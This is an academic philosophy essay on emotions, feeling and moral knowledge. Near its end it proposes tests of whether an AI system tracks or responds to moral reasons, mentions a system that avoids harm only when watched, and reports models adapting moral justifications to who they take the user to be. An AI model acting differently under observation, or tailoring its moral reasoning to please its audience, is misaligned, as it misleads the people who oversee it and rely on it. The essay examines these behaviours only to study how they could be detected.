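Roberts, Döring and Tappolet all hold that the feeling in an emotion is part of the evaluation, not something added to it. Mitchell, in *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes*, quotes Roberts as saying that affect is "the way the concern-based construal feels to the person". On this view, the father's dread is how the threat to his daughter strikes him. For Döring and Tappolet, the feeling of indignation or fear is likewise part of the experience that represents the injustice or danger.

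According to the inseparability thesis, you can't remove the feeling from a felt emotion and leave its presentation of value unchanged. Döring's version is the strongest, since Roberts and Tappolet allow for unfelt emotions.

Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, describes an intuition behind the thesis, which is that someone who has never felt amusement doesn't really know what an amusing thing is, however much people tell them about amusing things. Vanello shares this intuition but accepts that some people don't.

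### What "inseparable" could mean

A feeling and a value might go together for several reasons. Your fear might represent the dog as dangerous because of how the fear feels, or it might feel that way because it represents the dog as dangerous. Or the two might merely occur together in human beings, as hearts and kidneys do.

These views are hard to tell apart by studying ordinary people, but they have different consequences for creatures unlike us. If the feeling is what makes fear about danger, a creature without feelings has no state that is about danger in that way. If representing danger produces the feeling, any creature that represents danger in the right way will feel afraid. If the two only happen to occur together in humans, another creature could have either one alone.

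The idea that representation produces feeling comes from philosophers who think that what an experience represents completely determines what it is like. Mitchell points out that you can judge that something is bad for your body without feeling anything unpleasant, so representing badness isn't enough to make a state unpleasant. These philosophers therefore have to say what is special about the way pain represents badness, which is hard to do without mentioning that pain hurts.

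Vanello argues that Peter Goldie's arguments for inseparability could establish at most a necessary connection between how an emotion feels and what it says about value. Such a connection wouldn't show that feelings reveal values. Suppose a smoke alarm's wiring makes it impossible for its lamp to light up without the alarm sounding, or vice versa. The lamp still wouldn't be what detects the smoke.

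### Prinz on how a heartbeat can be about danger

In *Gut Reactions*, Prinz (2004) argues that emotions represent values, but not because of how they feel. On his account, a mental state registers whatever reliably causes it, but represents a thing only if evolution or learning has also given it the function of detecting that thing. He describes a representation as "set up to be set off by something". For example, a state in the visual system might register a sudden change in brightness but represent an edge, because its function is to detect edges.

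Suppose you see a snake. Your heart speeds up, your muscles tense, and a state in your brain responds to these changes. According to Prinz, that brain state is your fear. It registers the changes in your body, but he doesn't think it represents them. Knowing that your blood vessels have narrowed is of little use for survival, and it makes sense to run away from danger but not from your own heartbeat. Since the bodily changes usually happen when there is danger, the brain state indirectly responds to danger, and he argues that this is its function.

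He explains sadness the same way, as a state whose function is to detect the loss of something you value. A representation must be able to be wrong, and sadness can be, since alcohol or music can make you sad when you have lost nothing.

Prinz uses a comparison to explain how a perception of the body could represent something as complicated as the loss of something valued. A detector that warns drivers of police radar beeps, and the beep represents police radar because radar reliably sets it off and someone built the detector for that purpose. It does so even though no part of the beep means "police" or "radar". He also compares fear to the concept of a dog. People recognised dogs by their fur and barking long before anyone knew about genes. He calls the features by which people recognise dogs the "nominal content" of the concept, and what makes something a dog the "real content". The nominal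 content of fear is a pattern of bodily changes, and its real content is danger.

Prinz agrees with William James that emotional feelings are feelings of the body. If you imagine terror without the trembling, the sweaty palms and the pounding heart, he thinks no feeling of terror is left. But he thinks you feel these changes only when attention makes your perception of them available to working memory, the short-term store people use to reason and to report what they experience. A state could respond to danger and get your body ready to run even if that perception never became available to working memory. So on his theory, fear can represent danger without being felt.

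One of his arguments, if correct, supports the even stronger conclusion that a creature could detect danger without perceiving its body, let alone feeling it. To show that emotions have the function of detecting dangers and losses, he imagines mental states that track these things without tracking the body, and says they would still help a creature survive. He wouldn't call such a state an emotion, but it would have the same evaluative content as one.

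### Why does danger feel like this?

If the feeling of fear isn't what makes fear about danger, it is puzzling that danger produces dread rather than a warm glow. Prinz's theory, on which the feeling is a perception of bodily changes, gives a partial answer. The changes in fear prepare an animal to run or fight. An animal that relaxed whenever a predator came near would leave few descendants, so there is a good reason why danger produces these changes.

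But imagine a species that survives by lying still and warm when predators are near, and for whom this feels the way basking in the sun feels to us. If the state has the function of detecting danger, then on Prinz's theory it represents danger just as well as our fear does. Our dread would be connected to danger only by its history, and a different feeling could have represented danger instead, just as the radar detector could have used a different tone. Prinz could say that dread seems to be about danger because we are so used to the connection. That is hard to refute, but it would mean that feeling dread doesn't help you understand what danger is.

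Injustice is harder for the theory than danger, because it isn't clear that indignation has its own bodily pattern. Prinz relies partly on a 1990 study in which Levenson, Ekman and Friesen had people make emotional facial expressions and measured their bodily responses. Heart rate rose more in anger and fear than in happiness, and finger temperature rose more in anger than in fear. But the study covered only six emotions, and Prinz admits that it is difficult to predict the results for indignation. If indignation and anger at a personal insult feel the same in the body, something else would have to explain why only one of them is about injustice.

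### Feelings towards things

Goldie thinks that emotions involve feelings towards their objects, which theories like Prinz's leave out. He accepts that you can also learn something about the world from bodily feelings, such as that there is danger nearby. He compares coming to feel an emotion to Frank Jackson's example of a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red. When she finally sees it, she seems to learn something. Similarly, if you have always calmly known that something is dangerous and then come to fear it, you think of it in a new way.

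Deonna and Teroni complained that "feeling towards" is only a placeholder for whatever makes people aware of values. In *The Irreducibility of Emotional Phenomenology*, Mitchell tries to say what it stands for. He thinks emotions involve felt favour or disfavour towards their objects, and that this feeling is the vehicle of the emotion's evaluative content, meaning the part of the emotion that represents the object's value. On his view, you also experience the object's goodness or badness as what moves you to favour or disfavour it.

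This gives Mitchell a better answer than Prinz has to the question about the warm glow. A feeling of disfavour is already a feeling against something, so it isn't surprising that it goes with bad things. But danger, injustice and loss are all bad, and disfavour would suit any of them. Mitchell objects to modelling emotional feelings on pleasure and pain, partly because those seem to represent only goodness and badness, not more specific values such as being shameful or barbaric. The same objection seems to apply to felt disfavour, which in his general theory represents a thing only as minimally good or bad. If disfavour feels the same in fear and in indignation, then your understanding of the scene, not your feeling, must be what makes your indignation about injustice in particular.

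### Could emotional feelings consist of other feelings?

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel doubts that we need to suppose a special kind of emotional feeling. As Mitchell explains his view, the feeling of an emotion combines up to four familiar kinds of experience: bodily sensation, pleasure or displeasure, a felt pull towards some good end, and the experience of taking something to be true when you judge it. Fear differs from joy in its particular combination of these. If Kriegel is right, feeling could still help present a value, but it would do so through kinds of experience you can also have without any emotion.

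Mitchell has two examples against this. In the first, the beauty of Kandinsky's *Squares with Concentric Circles* strikes you in a gallery. He thinks you could be moved by it without noticing your body, having any pleasant sensation, wanting anything or making a judgement. Kriegel says this is difficult to imagine, and he has a point, because being moved by a painting may just be a quiet pleasure. Mitchell replies that the pleasure Kriegel has in mind is an awareness of your own state, while here the painting itself feels good to you. But Kriegel could widen his account of pleasure to include this.

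In the second example, you are at the dentist with a local anaesthetic. Your neck is stiff, the drill is uncomfortable, you want a healthy tooth, and you judge that the treatment is worth having. All four kinds of experience are present, but you may feel no emotion. If you also felt disfavour towards the surgery, you would be afraid of it. But the four experiences are about different things. The discomfort is in your tooth, the desire is for health, and the judgement concerns the treatment. If you felt repelled by the drill, wanted to get away from it and judged that it was about to injure you, it isn't obvious that you would need anything more to be afraid. So Mitchell has shown that having all four isn't enough for an emotion, but what's missing might be the right connection between them rather than another kind of feeling.

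### Poellner on the demands of value

Poellner (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion*, finds in Scheler and Sartre a reason why being aware of a value should involve feeling. On this view, to experience something as good is to experience it as deserving to exist or continue, and to experience it as bad is to experience it as deserving not to. The good thing makes a kind of demand on you, and in feeling approval you take up that demand. So you can't experience a value as a value without some felt approval or disapproval. Poellner denies that Scheler believed in a neutral awareness of value that comes before emotion.

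Poellner doesn't apply this to every emotion. He thinks fear is an unhelpful example, because it includes an awareness of yourself as threatened. His examples are awe at a landscape, indignation at a malicious remark, admiration for a just action and pity for someone in distress. He says you can have these emotions without any distinctive bodily feeling. For example, if you know you can't help someone, you may pity them without feeling ready to do anything. This is a problem for Prinz. He could reply, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, that the brain sometimes acts as if the body had changed when it hasn't. But if you felt pity this way, it should still seem to you that your body had changed.

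Poellner also argues against Dokic and Lemaire's suggestion that the value in an emotion comes from the person's beliefs. Even if you have firmly concluded that physical accomplishments are worthless, you might still watch a gymnastics competition and be struck by how terrific the gymnasts are. This is good evidence that your current beliefs don't supply the value, though habits left over from earlier beliefs might.

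Poellner has another example that is more directly about feeling. After an irritating day, you snap at your partner over an innocent remark. Your anger feels like a reaction to the remark, but the remark doesn't seem to deserve it. When you are indignant at a malicious remark, your indignation does seem deserved. Poellner thinks you can tell the difference from the experiences themselves. Sometimes you can, but people in a bad temper are often sure they have been wronged.

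Poellner's main argument also has a gap. If values make demands, then experiencing a value as a value means registering its demand. But this doesn't show that only a feeling can register it. Poellner contrasts felt approval with what he calls an "empty" judgement, which might not move you to do anything, but he doesn't consider a state that moves you immediately without being felt.

### If feelings aren't about anything

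Everyone in this debate so far, except Prinz, thinks that feelings help to present values. *The feeling theory of emotion and the object-directed emotions* (Whiting 2011) defends the view that emotions are simply feelings. The usual objection is that emotions such as fear are about something, and a mere feeling can't be. Whiting accepts that feelings aren't about anything, and uses this as part of his case against the perceptual theory. If he is right, emotions don't present values, so the inseparability thesis is false.

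Mitchell replies that when you see a colour, the felt character of your experience presents the colour to you, so a feeling can coherently present something. But this only shows that emotional feelings could be about things. The example of the innocent remark is better evidence that they are, because the difference between the two kinds of anger seems to be a felt difference in how you take the remark. Whiting would have to say that the difference lies in the thoughts that accompany your anger.

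### An unfeeling duplicate

An invented case makes the disagreement between these philosophers clearer. Suppose a creature watches the toddler's punishment without feeling anything, yet goes into a state that has all the causes and effects of your indignation. The state holds the creature's attention, makes its heart beat faster and gets it to step in. It also leads the creature to judge that the punishment is unjust, and even to say that it feels indignant. If the creature learns that the adult and the child are acting in a film, the state goes away. What does this state represent?

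Prinz's answer depends on the creature's history. If evolution or learning gave its state the same function as your indignation, the state represents whatever your indignation represents. If the creature has just come into existence by accident, its state has no function yet and represents nothing, even though the creature behaves the same way. Prinz might also doubt that the creature could be unfeeling, because he thinks perceptions become conscious by playing a certain role in the mind. But he allows that consciousness may depend on particular kinds of activity in brain cells, so a duplicate made of different materials might lack it.

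Tappolet could agree that the creature's state represents injustice, given her recent argument about how emotions represent value, though she would hesitate to call it an emotion. Roberts could agree too if the creature cares about the toddler, which depends on whether a creature can care without ever feeling anything. Kriegel would deny that the creature feels indignation, since it has none of the experiences he thinks that feeling consists of, but its judgement could still be about injustice.

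Döring has to say that the creature doesn't see the injustice of the punishment. She would probably compare it to the friend who can work out that something is amusing but doesn't find it amusing. The comparison isn't very good, because the friend has to reason his way to a conclusion, while the creature judges at once that the punishment is unjust and tries to stop it. Poellner would have a similar difficulty, because the creature has no felt disapproval, but its response isn't much like an empty judgement either.

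Mitchell imagines a similar case, in which someone has never had an unpleasant pain. Doctors teach her that certain bodily sensations are bad, and she learns to grimace, say "ow" and protect herself, until she does all this without thinking. Nobody watching could tell that she doesn't feel pain as other people do. Mitchell says the evaluative content of her experience is "significantly impoverished", because she doesn't experience the state of her body as having the power to move her. He doesn't say that she fails to represent it as bad. If the same is true of the duplicate, its state could represent the punishment as unjust and move it to act, but the duplicate would never experience the injustice as moving it.

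Whiting would say that the creature has no indignation, because indignation is a feeling. But he would also say the creature is just as aware of the injustice as you are, because your feeling doesn't make you aware of injustice either.

The example doesn't settle who is right, since each philosopher's answer follows from a theory they already hold. Someone who thinks feelings have effects of their own could also object that you can't take away a feeling and keep all its effects. But the example does make the inseparability thesis look less far-reaching. Most of its defenders can accept that an unfelt state represents a punishment as unjust, if they deny that it presents the injustice the way a felt emotion does. To show that this difference matters for knowledge, they need something like Vanello's claim about amusement to be true of injustice too.

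### Do people have emotions they don't feel?

If people sometimes have emotions without feeling them, that might seem to settle whether an emotion's content depends on how it feels. Kriegel's *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion* mentions unconscious emotions as one of two problems that philosophers consider fatal to the old theory that emotions are just feelings.

Prinz gives the example of someone who is afraid of flying. During take-off, a friend tells her a funny story, and for a moment she is amused and isn't aware of any fear. But she never stops gripping the armrests. Prinz thinks it is reasonable to say that her fear continued without her feeling it. Goldie similarly describes a driver who isn't aware of being afraid, although his behaviour and bodily reactions show that he is.

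Prinz also cites several experiments. In one from 1993, women with a phobia of spiders were given tasks that brought them closer and closer to spiders. Those who had taken a drug that blocks the body's opioids completed fewer tasks than those who had taken a placebo, but both groups reported the same amount of fear. In a 1992 study, cocaine users could press buttons to get either saline or cocaine through a drip. At very low doses, they reported no difference between the two but pressed the cocaine button more often. In a 2002 study, people who had seen sad faces too briefly to notice them were more likely to choose upbeat music, although they reported no change in mood.

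These results are weaker evidence than they look. The women in the spider study did feel afraid, so at most there was a difference in their fear that they couldn't detect. The cocaine users may have developed a preference for one button without having any emotion. The faces seem to have affected people's moods, which aren't emotions in the sense that matters here. More generally, people's reports show only what is access conscious, in Block's sense, and they might feel things they don't have access to. Prinz replies that the experimenters asked people to pay attention to how they felt, and that people can normally report their feelings when they do this. His reply is reasonable, but it assumes people can detect quite small differences in how they feel.

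If unfelt emotions do exist, though, they would show that an emotion can represent a value without being felt at that moment. Someone who thinks the content depends on feeling could reply that the unfelt emotion gets its content from earlier ones that the person did feel. Mitchell says something like this about the reflex of recoiling from a spider, which he thinks may come from a disposition acquired through an earlier, conscious fear. To rule this out, you would need to find someone who had never felt fear but had a state that represented danger in the way fear does. Even if people do feel all their emotions, the feeling and the content might only happen to go together in humans.

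Evidence about unfelt emotions in people probably can't settle the question, because the people studied have all had feelings before. If a language model has emotion-like states but has never felt anything, those states can't get their content from its own earlier feelings. They would need to get it from their function, or perhaps from the feelings of the people who wrote its training text.

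## Can emotions give moral knowledge, and is there another way to get it?

Suppose a friend asks how you know that punishing the toddler was unjust. You might answer that it is unjust to punish people for accidents. If she asks how you know that, you might say that people deserve punishment only for things they can control, and she can question that too. Each answer is another moral belief, which can support the previous one only if you have some justification for it. Citing ordinary facts, such as that the boy dropped his ice cream by accident, doesn't obviously help, because many philosophers doubt that any moral conclusions, except a few trivial ones, follow from non-moral premises alone. This regress makes it hard to see how anyone comes to have a justified moral belief in the first place.

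Rationalists hold that people can know some moral principles just by thinking about them. Coherentists hold that moral beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, although a reprehensible outlook can also be coherent. In *Moral Experience*, the philosopher James Hutton defends a third answer, which he calls moral empiricism. He thinks experiences of particular situations justify moral beliefs, and that these experiences are emotions. If your indignation gives you a reason to believe the punishment is unjust without itself depending on a moral belief, your friend's questions can stop there.

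### A utilitarian watches *Roots*

Hutton borrows the example of Fred, a convinced utilitarian, from the philosopher Richard Werner. Fred has read the literature and accepts that slavery would be justified in the rare cases where it did enough good. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America, and gives up utilitarianism because it now seems obvious to him that slavery is wrong. He can't have inferred this from his principles, since it contradicts them. The series probably didn't remind him of a principle he had overlooked either, because he had already thought hard about slavery.

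Hutton compares Fred with two other imaginary utilitarians. Barney understands what the characters think and feel, but he lacks emotional empathy, so he feels nothing as he watches. Research suggests that people like Barney tend to make moral judgments by applying learned rules, so Hutton expects him to remain a utilitarian. Wilma reads the novel instead of watching the series. She is as horrified as Fred and changes her mind too, though she sees only words on a page. Hutton concludes that Fred's emotion changed his mind, not anything he saw or heard.

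The comparison with Barney is weaker than it looks, because if Barney has never felt empathy, he may also lack concerns and habits of attention that other people developed by feeling it. A better comparison would be with someone who has ordinary emotions but was numb that evening. Even if horror did change Fred's mind, propaganda films change people's minds in the same way, so Hutton needs a further argument to show that emotions can justify the beliefs they cause.

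### How guilt could make a hanging look wrong

Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, gives an argument of this kind for a slightly different view. He starts with George Orwell's essay about a hanging. Orwell writes that he first saw the wrongness of cutting a life short when the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows. Hutton explores the possibility that Orwell literally saw this wrongness.

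The first premise is that a person's other mental states can change how things look or sound to them, which philosophers call cognitive penetration. Hutton's example is a recording of speech that has been turned into whistles. At first you hear a meaningless jumble, but after you listen to the original sentence, you hear words in the whistles. Hutton also cites experiments in which emotions seem to alter how people perceive things like size and distance. He calls this a promising hypothesis, not an established fact, because the emotions may only have redirected people's attention.

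The second premise is that moral emotions, such as guilt, roughly track right and wrong. If so, Orwell's guilt could make the hanging look wrong to him.

Hutton then asks when such an experience would justify a belief. People are normally entitled to believe what they see, but an experience may not justify a belief if its source is faulty. In one example, Julia has concluded through bad reasoning that homosexuality is wrong, and this belief makes a kiss between two men look wrong to her. Seeing the kiss this way gives her no further justification for the belief. If all moral perceptions came from moral beliefs, they wouldn't help with the regress. Katherine doesn't have Julia's belief, but the kiss outrages her, and her outrage makes it look wrong. Hutton accepts that Katherine isn't justified either. So a moral perception that comes from an emotion can justify a belief only if the emotion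 is justified.

The last premise is Deonna and Teroni's view that a justified emotion requires only some non-moral information and a response that fits it. Orwell has to be aware that he and his companions are killing a healthy man and respond with guilt, and neither requires a justified moral belief. According to Hutton, people learn to respond fittingly through upbringing and habit, not by accepting principles. If Orwell has learned to respond well, his guilt is justified, and so is the belief he forms when the hanging looks wrong to him.

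The philosopher Robert Cowan objects that the guilt seems to provide all the justification, and that the perception adds none. Hutton replies that this depends on what guilt is. According to the attitudinal theory, guilt doesn't have wrongness in its content, so it may be unable to justify a belief about wrongness. The perceptual system might then turn the guilt into an experience that does have this content. This view is coherent, but in *Moral Experience* Hutton himself wrote that there was no evidence that emotions produce perceptions with moral content, and argued that such perceptions would have nothing left to explain. Hutton's solution to the regress is more plausible if Orwell's guilt justifies his belief directly.

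The last premise is also open to question, because Hutton explains how emotions could stop the regress but not why only emotions could. Orwell's guilt can stop it because he has a good disposition to respond to non-moral facts, and he doesn't have to justify having it. But a similar upbringing could give someone a disposition to *judge*, calmly and without working it out from a principle, that such a killing is wrong. Hutton could reply that a judgment needs a reason, but an emotion needs one too, as Katherine's case shows, and the calm person can cite the same facts as Orwell.

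### Seeing a wrong without emotion

*Moral Perception Defended* (Audi, 2015) argues that people can perceive wrongs with or without emotion. If you watch someone slash another man's tyres, you see the wrong by seeing the slashing, much as you see a tree by seeing its colours and shape. You also need some background knowledge, such as whose car it is. A dog could see the slashing too, but you also have a felt sense that the act is wrong. Audi thinks this sense is integrated with your perception of the slashing and isn't a separate reaction to it. It may be disapproval or revulsion, or just an impression that something doesn't fit, as when you see aid workers give a small family a larger box of food than everyone else.

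One common objection to the idea that we can perceive wrongness is that it has no characteristic look. Another is that perceiving something seems to require that it affect you, and wrongness may not cause anything. Audi answers that a moral perception doesn't have to be like a picture, and that the wrong act itself, such as a slashing, can affect the perceiver. He compares this to seeing that a man is furious. You see his fury through its effects, such as his red face and shouting, while you see a wrong through the facts that make it wrong. Audi thinks both can be ways of perceiving.

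Audi's answer to the regress is similar to Hutton's, but it doesn't require emotion. He holds that a child who sees a stabbing may have grounds for thinking that the attacker is doing wrong, even if she doesn't yet believe that stabbings in general are wrong. She has to be sensitive to the facts that make the stabbing wrong, but she doesn't need a principle that connects them with wrongness. It is doubtful that we *perceive* unfairness without emotion, because an unemotional impression of unfairness is hard to distinguish from a quick judgment that a distribution is unfair. But this doubt matters less for knowledge, because a quick judgment could also come from the kind of sensitivity Audi describes.

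Preston Werner also argues that people perceive moral properties. In *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016), he begins from evidence that people with impaired emotional empathy experience some moral situations differently from other people. He argues that the best explanation is that other people's experiences represent badness. Hutton thinks the emotions themselves could explain the difference. Wilma's case supports Hutton, since she changes her mind about slavery without seeing any of it.

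Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, describes two ways a moral property could enter an experience. The experience might represent the property, as the word "notebook" represents notebooks without containing any. Or the property might be part of the experience, so that you are directly acquainted with it. Werner thinks acquaintance, if we have it, could help explain how people know that morality has a kind of authority that etiquette lacks. You can ignore the rule about where to put the salad fork if you don't care about etiquette, but not caring about cruelty doesn't excuse being cruel. He doesn't claim to show that we have this acquaintance.

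### Noticing the woman with the shopping bags

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, propose a more modest view, on which people don't have to perceive wrongness itself. They claim that perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to "moral difference-makers", the features that make a moral difference in a situation. In an example they take from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her but isn't paying much attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Moral difference-makers are usually non-moral features, and they vary with the context. The colour of a traffic light rarely matters morally, but it does when a car has just hit a pedestrian.

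They think this can explain why virtuous people notice things others miss, make fewer mistakes about them, and recognise that a situation raises a moral question before applying any theory. Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that the evidence for their view mostly concerns cognitive rather than perceptual processes. If so, the skill might still exist, but it would involve thinking more than seeing.

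Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts that people have this skill but has two objections to relying on it. The first is that it doesn't give them moral knowledge. Joan's attention makes her aware that the woman is uncomfortable, but that is a non-moral fact, and she needs some other ability to get from it to the belief that she ought to offer her seat. Often the relevant facts aren't perceptible. To recognise that a politician's remark contains a coded racist message, for example, you have to know something about social history and how people have used the words.

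The second objection is that attention can't explain moral conversions, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with their existing ones. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that social progress could justify executions. Then he saw a man guillotined in Paris and heard the head fall into the box, and he became certain that no theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads and that heads make a noise when they fall. If a friend had mentioned these facts in an argument about progress, they wouldn't have persuaded him. So Hutton thinks that Tolstoy's horror changed his mind, and that closer attention to these facts couldn't have.

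The first objection succeeds against anyone who thinks attention is enough for moral knowledge. The second is less conclusive, because knowing a fact is different from having it vividly in mind. Orwell surely knew that the prisoner was conscious, but watching him avoid a puddle may have made Orwell realise how much that mattered. Still, this realisation is a moral one, so Hutton is right that it must have required something besides attention. That could have been horror or guilt, or a judgment Orwell made once he had the fact clearly in view.

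Hutton also suggests that emotions explain much of the skill that Vance and Werner describe, because an emotion holds your attention on its object. If you start to get angry at a remark, you look more closely at the speaker, and you may notice a wry smile that shows he was joking. This is plausible for many cases, but Joan could look out for people who need a seat out of habit, without feeling anything first.

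### What if your emotions are often wrong?

Even if emotions can justify moral beliefs in principle, they may go wrong too often to give anyone knowledge. People who grow up in a homophobic society tend to feel indignation when nothing warrants it. Bad moods, hangovers and irritating noises also seem to affect moral emotions, although some of the research is uncertain. If you formed a moral belief every time you had a moral emotion, many of those beliefs would be false. And if knowledge has to come from a reliable method, even the true ones wouldn't be knowledge.

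In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, Hutton (2025) accepts that emotions are unreliable but points out that you don't have to believe all of them. Suppose Amina and Saira see equally well, and their visual experiences are accurate 99% of the time by day and 50% at night. Each has 500 experiences by day and 500 at night. Amina believes everything she sees, so 74.5% of her beliefs are true. Saira suspends judgment at night, so 99% of hers are true.

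Hutton thinks people can filter their emotions in a similar way. Signs that an emotion may be unfitting include embarrassment about having it, a feeling of doubt, a mood you can't account for, a clash with your other beliefs, and other people's reactions. In his example, Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, 800 of them fitting. She feels embarrassed about 160 of the unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones. If she forms beliefs only when she isn't embarrassed, she has 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so 95% are true. If she also suspends judgment when she has doubts, and this removes 32 of the false beliefs and 8 of the true ones, she has 752 true beliefs and 8 false ones, so 98.9% are true.

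The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that Amina is embarrassed about four-fifths of her unfitting emotions. If the upbringing that made her indignant at gay couples also taught her that such indignation is proper, she won't be embarrassed by it. Suppose she is embarrassed by only 40 of her 200 unfitting emotions, and still by 40 of the fitting ones. Then she forms 920 beliefs, of which 760 are true. That is about 83%, hardly better than the 80% she would get by believing every emotion. Talking to other people helps only if they don't share her biases. Hutton accepts that some people's emotions are too distorted, or their warning signs too poor, for them to get moral knowledge this way.

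His reply is also hard to reconcile with his examples of conversion. Tolstoy's horror clashed with his belief that progress could justify executions, and such a clash is one of the signs that Hutton tells people to heed. If Tolstoy and Fred had followed this advice, Tolstoy would have suspended judgment about the execution, and Fred about slavery. Hutton says that bad moral beliefs can get in the way of knowledge, but Tolstoy couldn't have known in advance that his beliefs were the bad ones.

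When an emotion clashes with a theory, the best response may be to think again rather than dismiss the emotion. If Tolstoy's horror persisted when he was calm and well rested, and if people with other views shared it, he would have some reason to trust it over his theory. He could then get knowledge partly from his horror, but he would also be relying on reflection and on other people.

### Charm and injustice

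Johnston (2001) goes further in *The Authority of Affect*, arguing that people can become aware of some values, such as beauty and charm, only through affect. By affect he means feelings like delight and revulsion. Someone who had never been charmed by anything might learn which people and places others call charming, but she wouldn't know what they saw in those people and places. By the authority of affect, Johnston means that when something charms you, your feeling makes your desire for more of it intelligible. He thinks this would be hard to understand if you were only projecting your own feelings onto things.

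Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston hasn't ruled out either the projective view or the view that values are dispositions to cause certain feelings. Wedgwood also thinks feelings could reveal values without our literally sensing them. This second point supports Johnston's view as much as it undermines it, because feelings could then be necessary for knowing about some values even if the comparison with the senses fails.

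Johnston's claim is convincing for charm but less so for injustice. Suppose you read in a detailed letter that a candidate's lectures are charming. You can know from the letter that they are, but until you hear one, you are missing most of what there is to know about their charm. Now suppose a judge learns from a file that a man went to prison because the police forged the evidence against him. She can know that this was unjust, explain why, compare it with other injustices, and order his release, all without feeling indignant. It is hard to say what, if anything, she doesn't know about the injustice. This suggests that, on the question Döring left open, injustice is more like danger than like being funny.

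Some philosophers would object that you can't separate injustice from indignation so easily. According to fitting-attitude accounts, to have a value is to be a fitting object of a certain emotion. An unjust act, for example, is one that merits indignation. (John McDowell holds a related view, comparing values to colours, which are real but depend on how people respond to them.) If such an account is right, you can't fully understand what injustice is without some idea of what indignation is, and someone who has never felt indignation may find it difficult to form that idea.

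But you can know that an act merits indignation without feeling indignant, just as you can know that a stranger has reason to grieve without grieving. Feeling indignant doesn't prove that an act merits indignation either, since the kiss didn't merit Katherine's outrage. You have to decide that from the facts about the act, such as whether the toddler dropped his ice cream by accident. So although fitting-attitude accounts make indignation part of what injustice is, they don't imply that you have to feel it to find out what is unjust.

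### One source, or the only one?

Hutton distinguishes a modest version of moral empiricism, on which emotion is one source of moral knowledge among others, from an ambitious version, on which all moral knowledge ultimately rests on emotion. The modest version is plausible. Indignation is probably reliable enough to give knowledge in many ordinary cases, provided the person had a decent upbringing and checks their emotions against other evidence. It can also alert people to wrongs that their principles allow, as it did for Fred.

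One problem for the ambitious version is that people also learn what is wrong from each other. Hutton himself says in a footnote that people without emotional empathy can know that it is wrong to harm animals, by reasoning or because someone has told them. Many philosophers find it odd to rely on testimony about morality. If you stopped eating meat only because a friend whose judgment you trust told you it was wrong, you might know that it is wrong, but you couldn't say why, and you wouldn't know whether eating oysters is wrong too. Your friend could fix much of this by explaining her reasons. Once you know that she objects to making animals suffer, you can work out for yourself what that implies about oysters.

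Explanations may leave something out. Werner quotes the philosopher Heather Logue's suggestion that seeing something gives you an insight into what it is like that trustworthy testimony doesn't. If the same is true of morality, a person who relied on testimony might know that cruelty is wrong without grasping the authority that sets this wrong apart from bad table manners. But people can also explain this difference, for instance by saying that not caring about cruelty doesn't excuse it. So testimony may leave out the experience of being moved by the wrong rather than a further fact about it.

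A defender of the ambitious version can accept all this and say that testimony only passes knowledge on. The friend who told you about meat must have learned it somehow, and if she learned it from someone else, we can ask how that person learned it. Inference also relies on earlier moral knowledge, because it needs moral premises. Moral theory doesn't obviously help either, because philosophers usually test theories against judgments about cases, and those judgments may come from emotions. If so, anyone who learns morality without feeling depends on other people who did feel something.

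To establish this, though, Hutton would have to show that nobody can get moral knowledge by rational intuition, or by the kind of calm, trained judgment that seems to meet the same conditions as a fitting emotion. He calls rational intuition mysterious, but he hasn't shown that it doesn't exist. He also grants that if there were compelling arguments for a theory such as act-utilitarianism, everyone's moral emotions would probably be misleading and impossible to correct. People would then have moral knowledge reached in spite of their emotions.

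A person who has never felt indignation can still know that a particular punishment is unjust, even if people first discovered injustice by feeling indignant. She may have learned from others which facts make a punishment unjust, and she can check whether this one was harsh and whether the child dropped the ice cream by accident. It is harder to say whether she could recognise a kind of injustice that nobody had described to her.

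## How does tracking what makes acts wrong differ from responding to moral reasons?

If someone who has never felt indignation can learn which facts make a punishment unjust, perhaps a machine can too. But a machine that sorts just punishments from unjust ones might rely on something that only correlates with those facts. And even if it relies on the right facts, it may not treat them as reasons to do anything. You can tell these possibilities apart by asking what the machine would do if you changed the case.

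### Four relations to wrongness

A system may track only a correlate of wrongness. Suppose it labels the toddler's punishment unjust because the adult is shouting. If the adult gave the same punishment in a calm voice, the system would not label it unjust, although the punishment would be just as unjust.

A system tracks the base features if its output depends on what makes the punishment unjust, such as its harshness and the boy having dropped his ice cream by accident. Such a system still labels the punishment unjust when the adult speaks calmly, but not when the adult shouts just as loudly only to tell off an older child who threw the ice cream at his sister. You need both tests, because a system that called everything unjust would pass the first.

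A system treats the base features as counting against an act if they affect what it chooses or recommends. To test this, you have to give it a choice. If one way of dealing with spilled food would hurt a child who did nothing wrong, the system should be less inclined to choose it. The hurt should still count against the act even when something else outweighs it. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, describes someone who judges it wrong to break a promise, then learns that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and then learns that many more people died as a result. Her verdict changes twice, but the promise presumably matters throughout. If she found a way to save everyone and keep the promise, she would take it, and so should a system that treats promises as reasons.

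A test should also remove any reward for choosing well. McDowell (1979) points out in *Virtue and Reason* that an act doesn't show kindness if the person needed an extra incentive, such as a good reputation. Likewise, a system that avoids hurting children only when someone is checking doesn't treat their pain as a reason.

Finally, a system may understand why the features matter. In the toddler's case, it would understand that the punishment is bad for him and that an accident gives nobody a good reason to impose it. We can test this understanding with unfamiliar cases. A system that knows only about harsh punishments for spilled food should see the same objection to ignoring a child for a week because he wet the bed. It should also see that the objection doesn't apply to a nurse whose injection hurts a child who has done nothing wrong. A good explanation is some evidence of understanding,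 but the system might be reciting it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to who they took the user to be.

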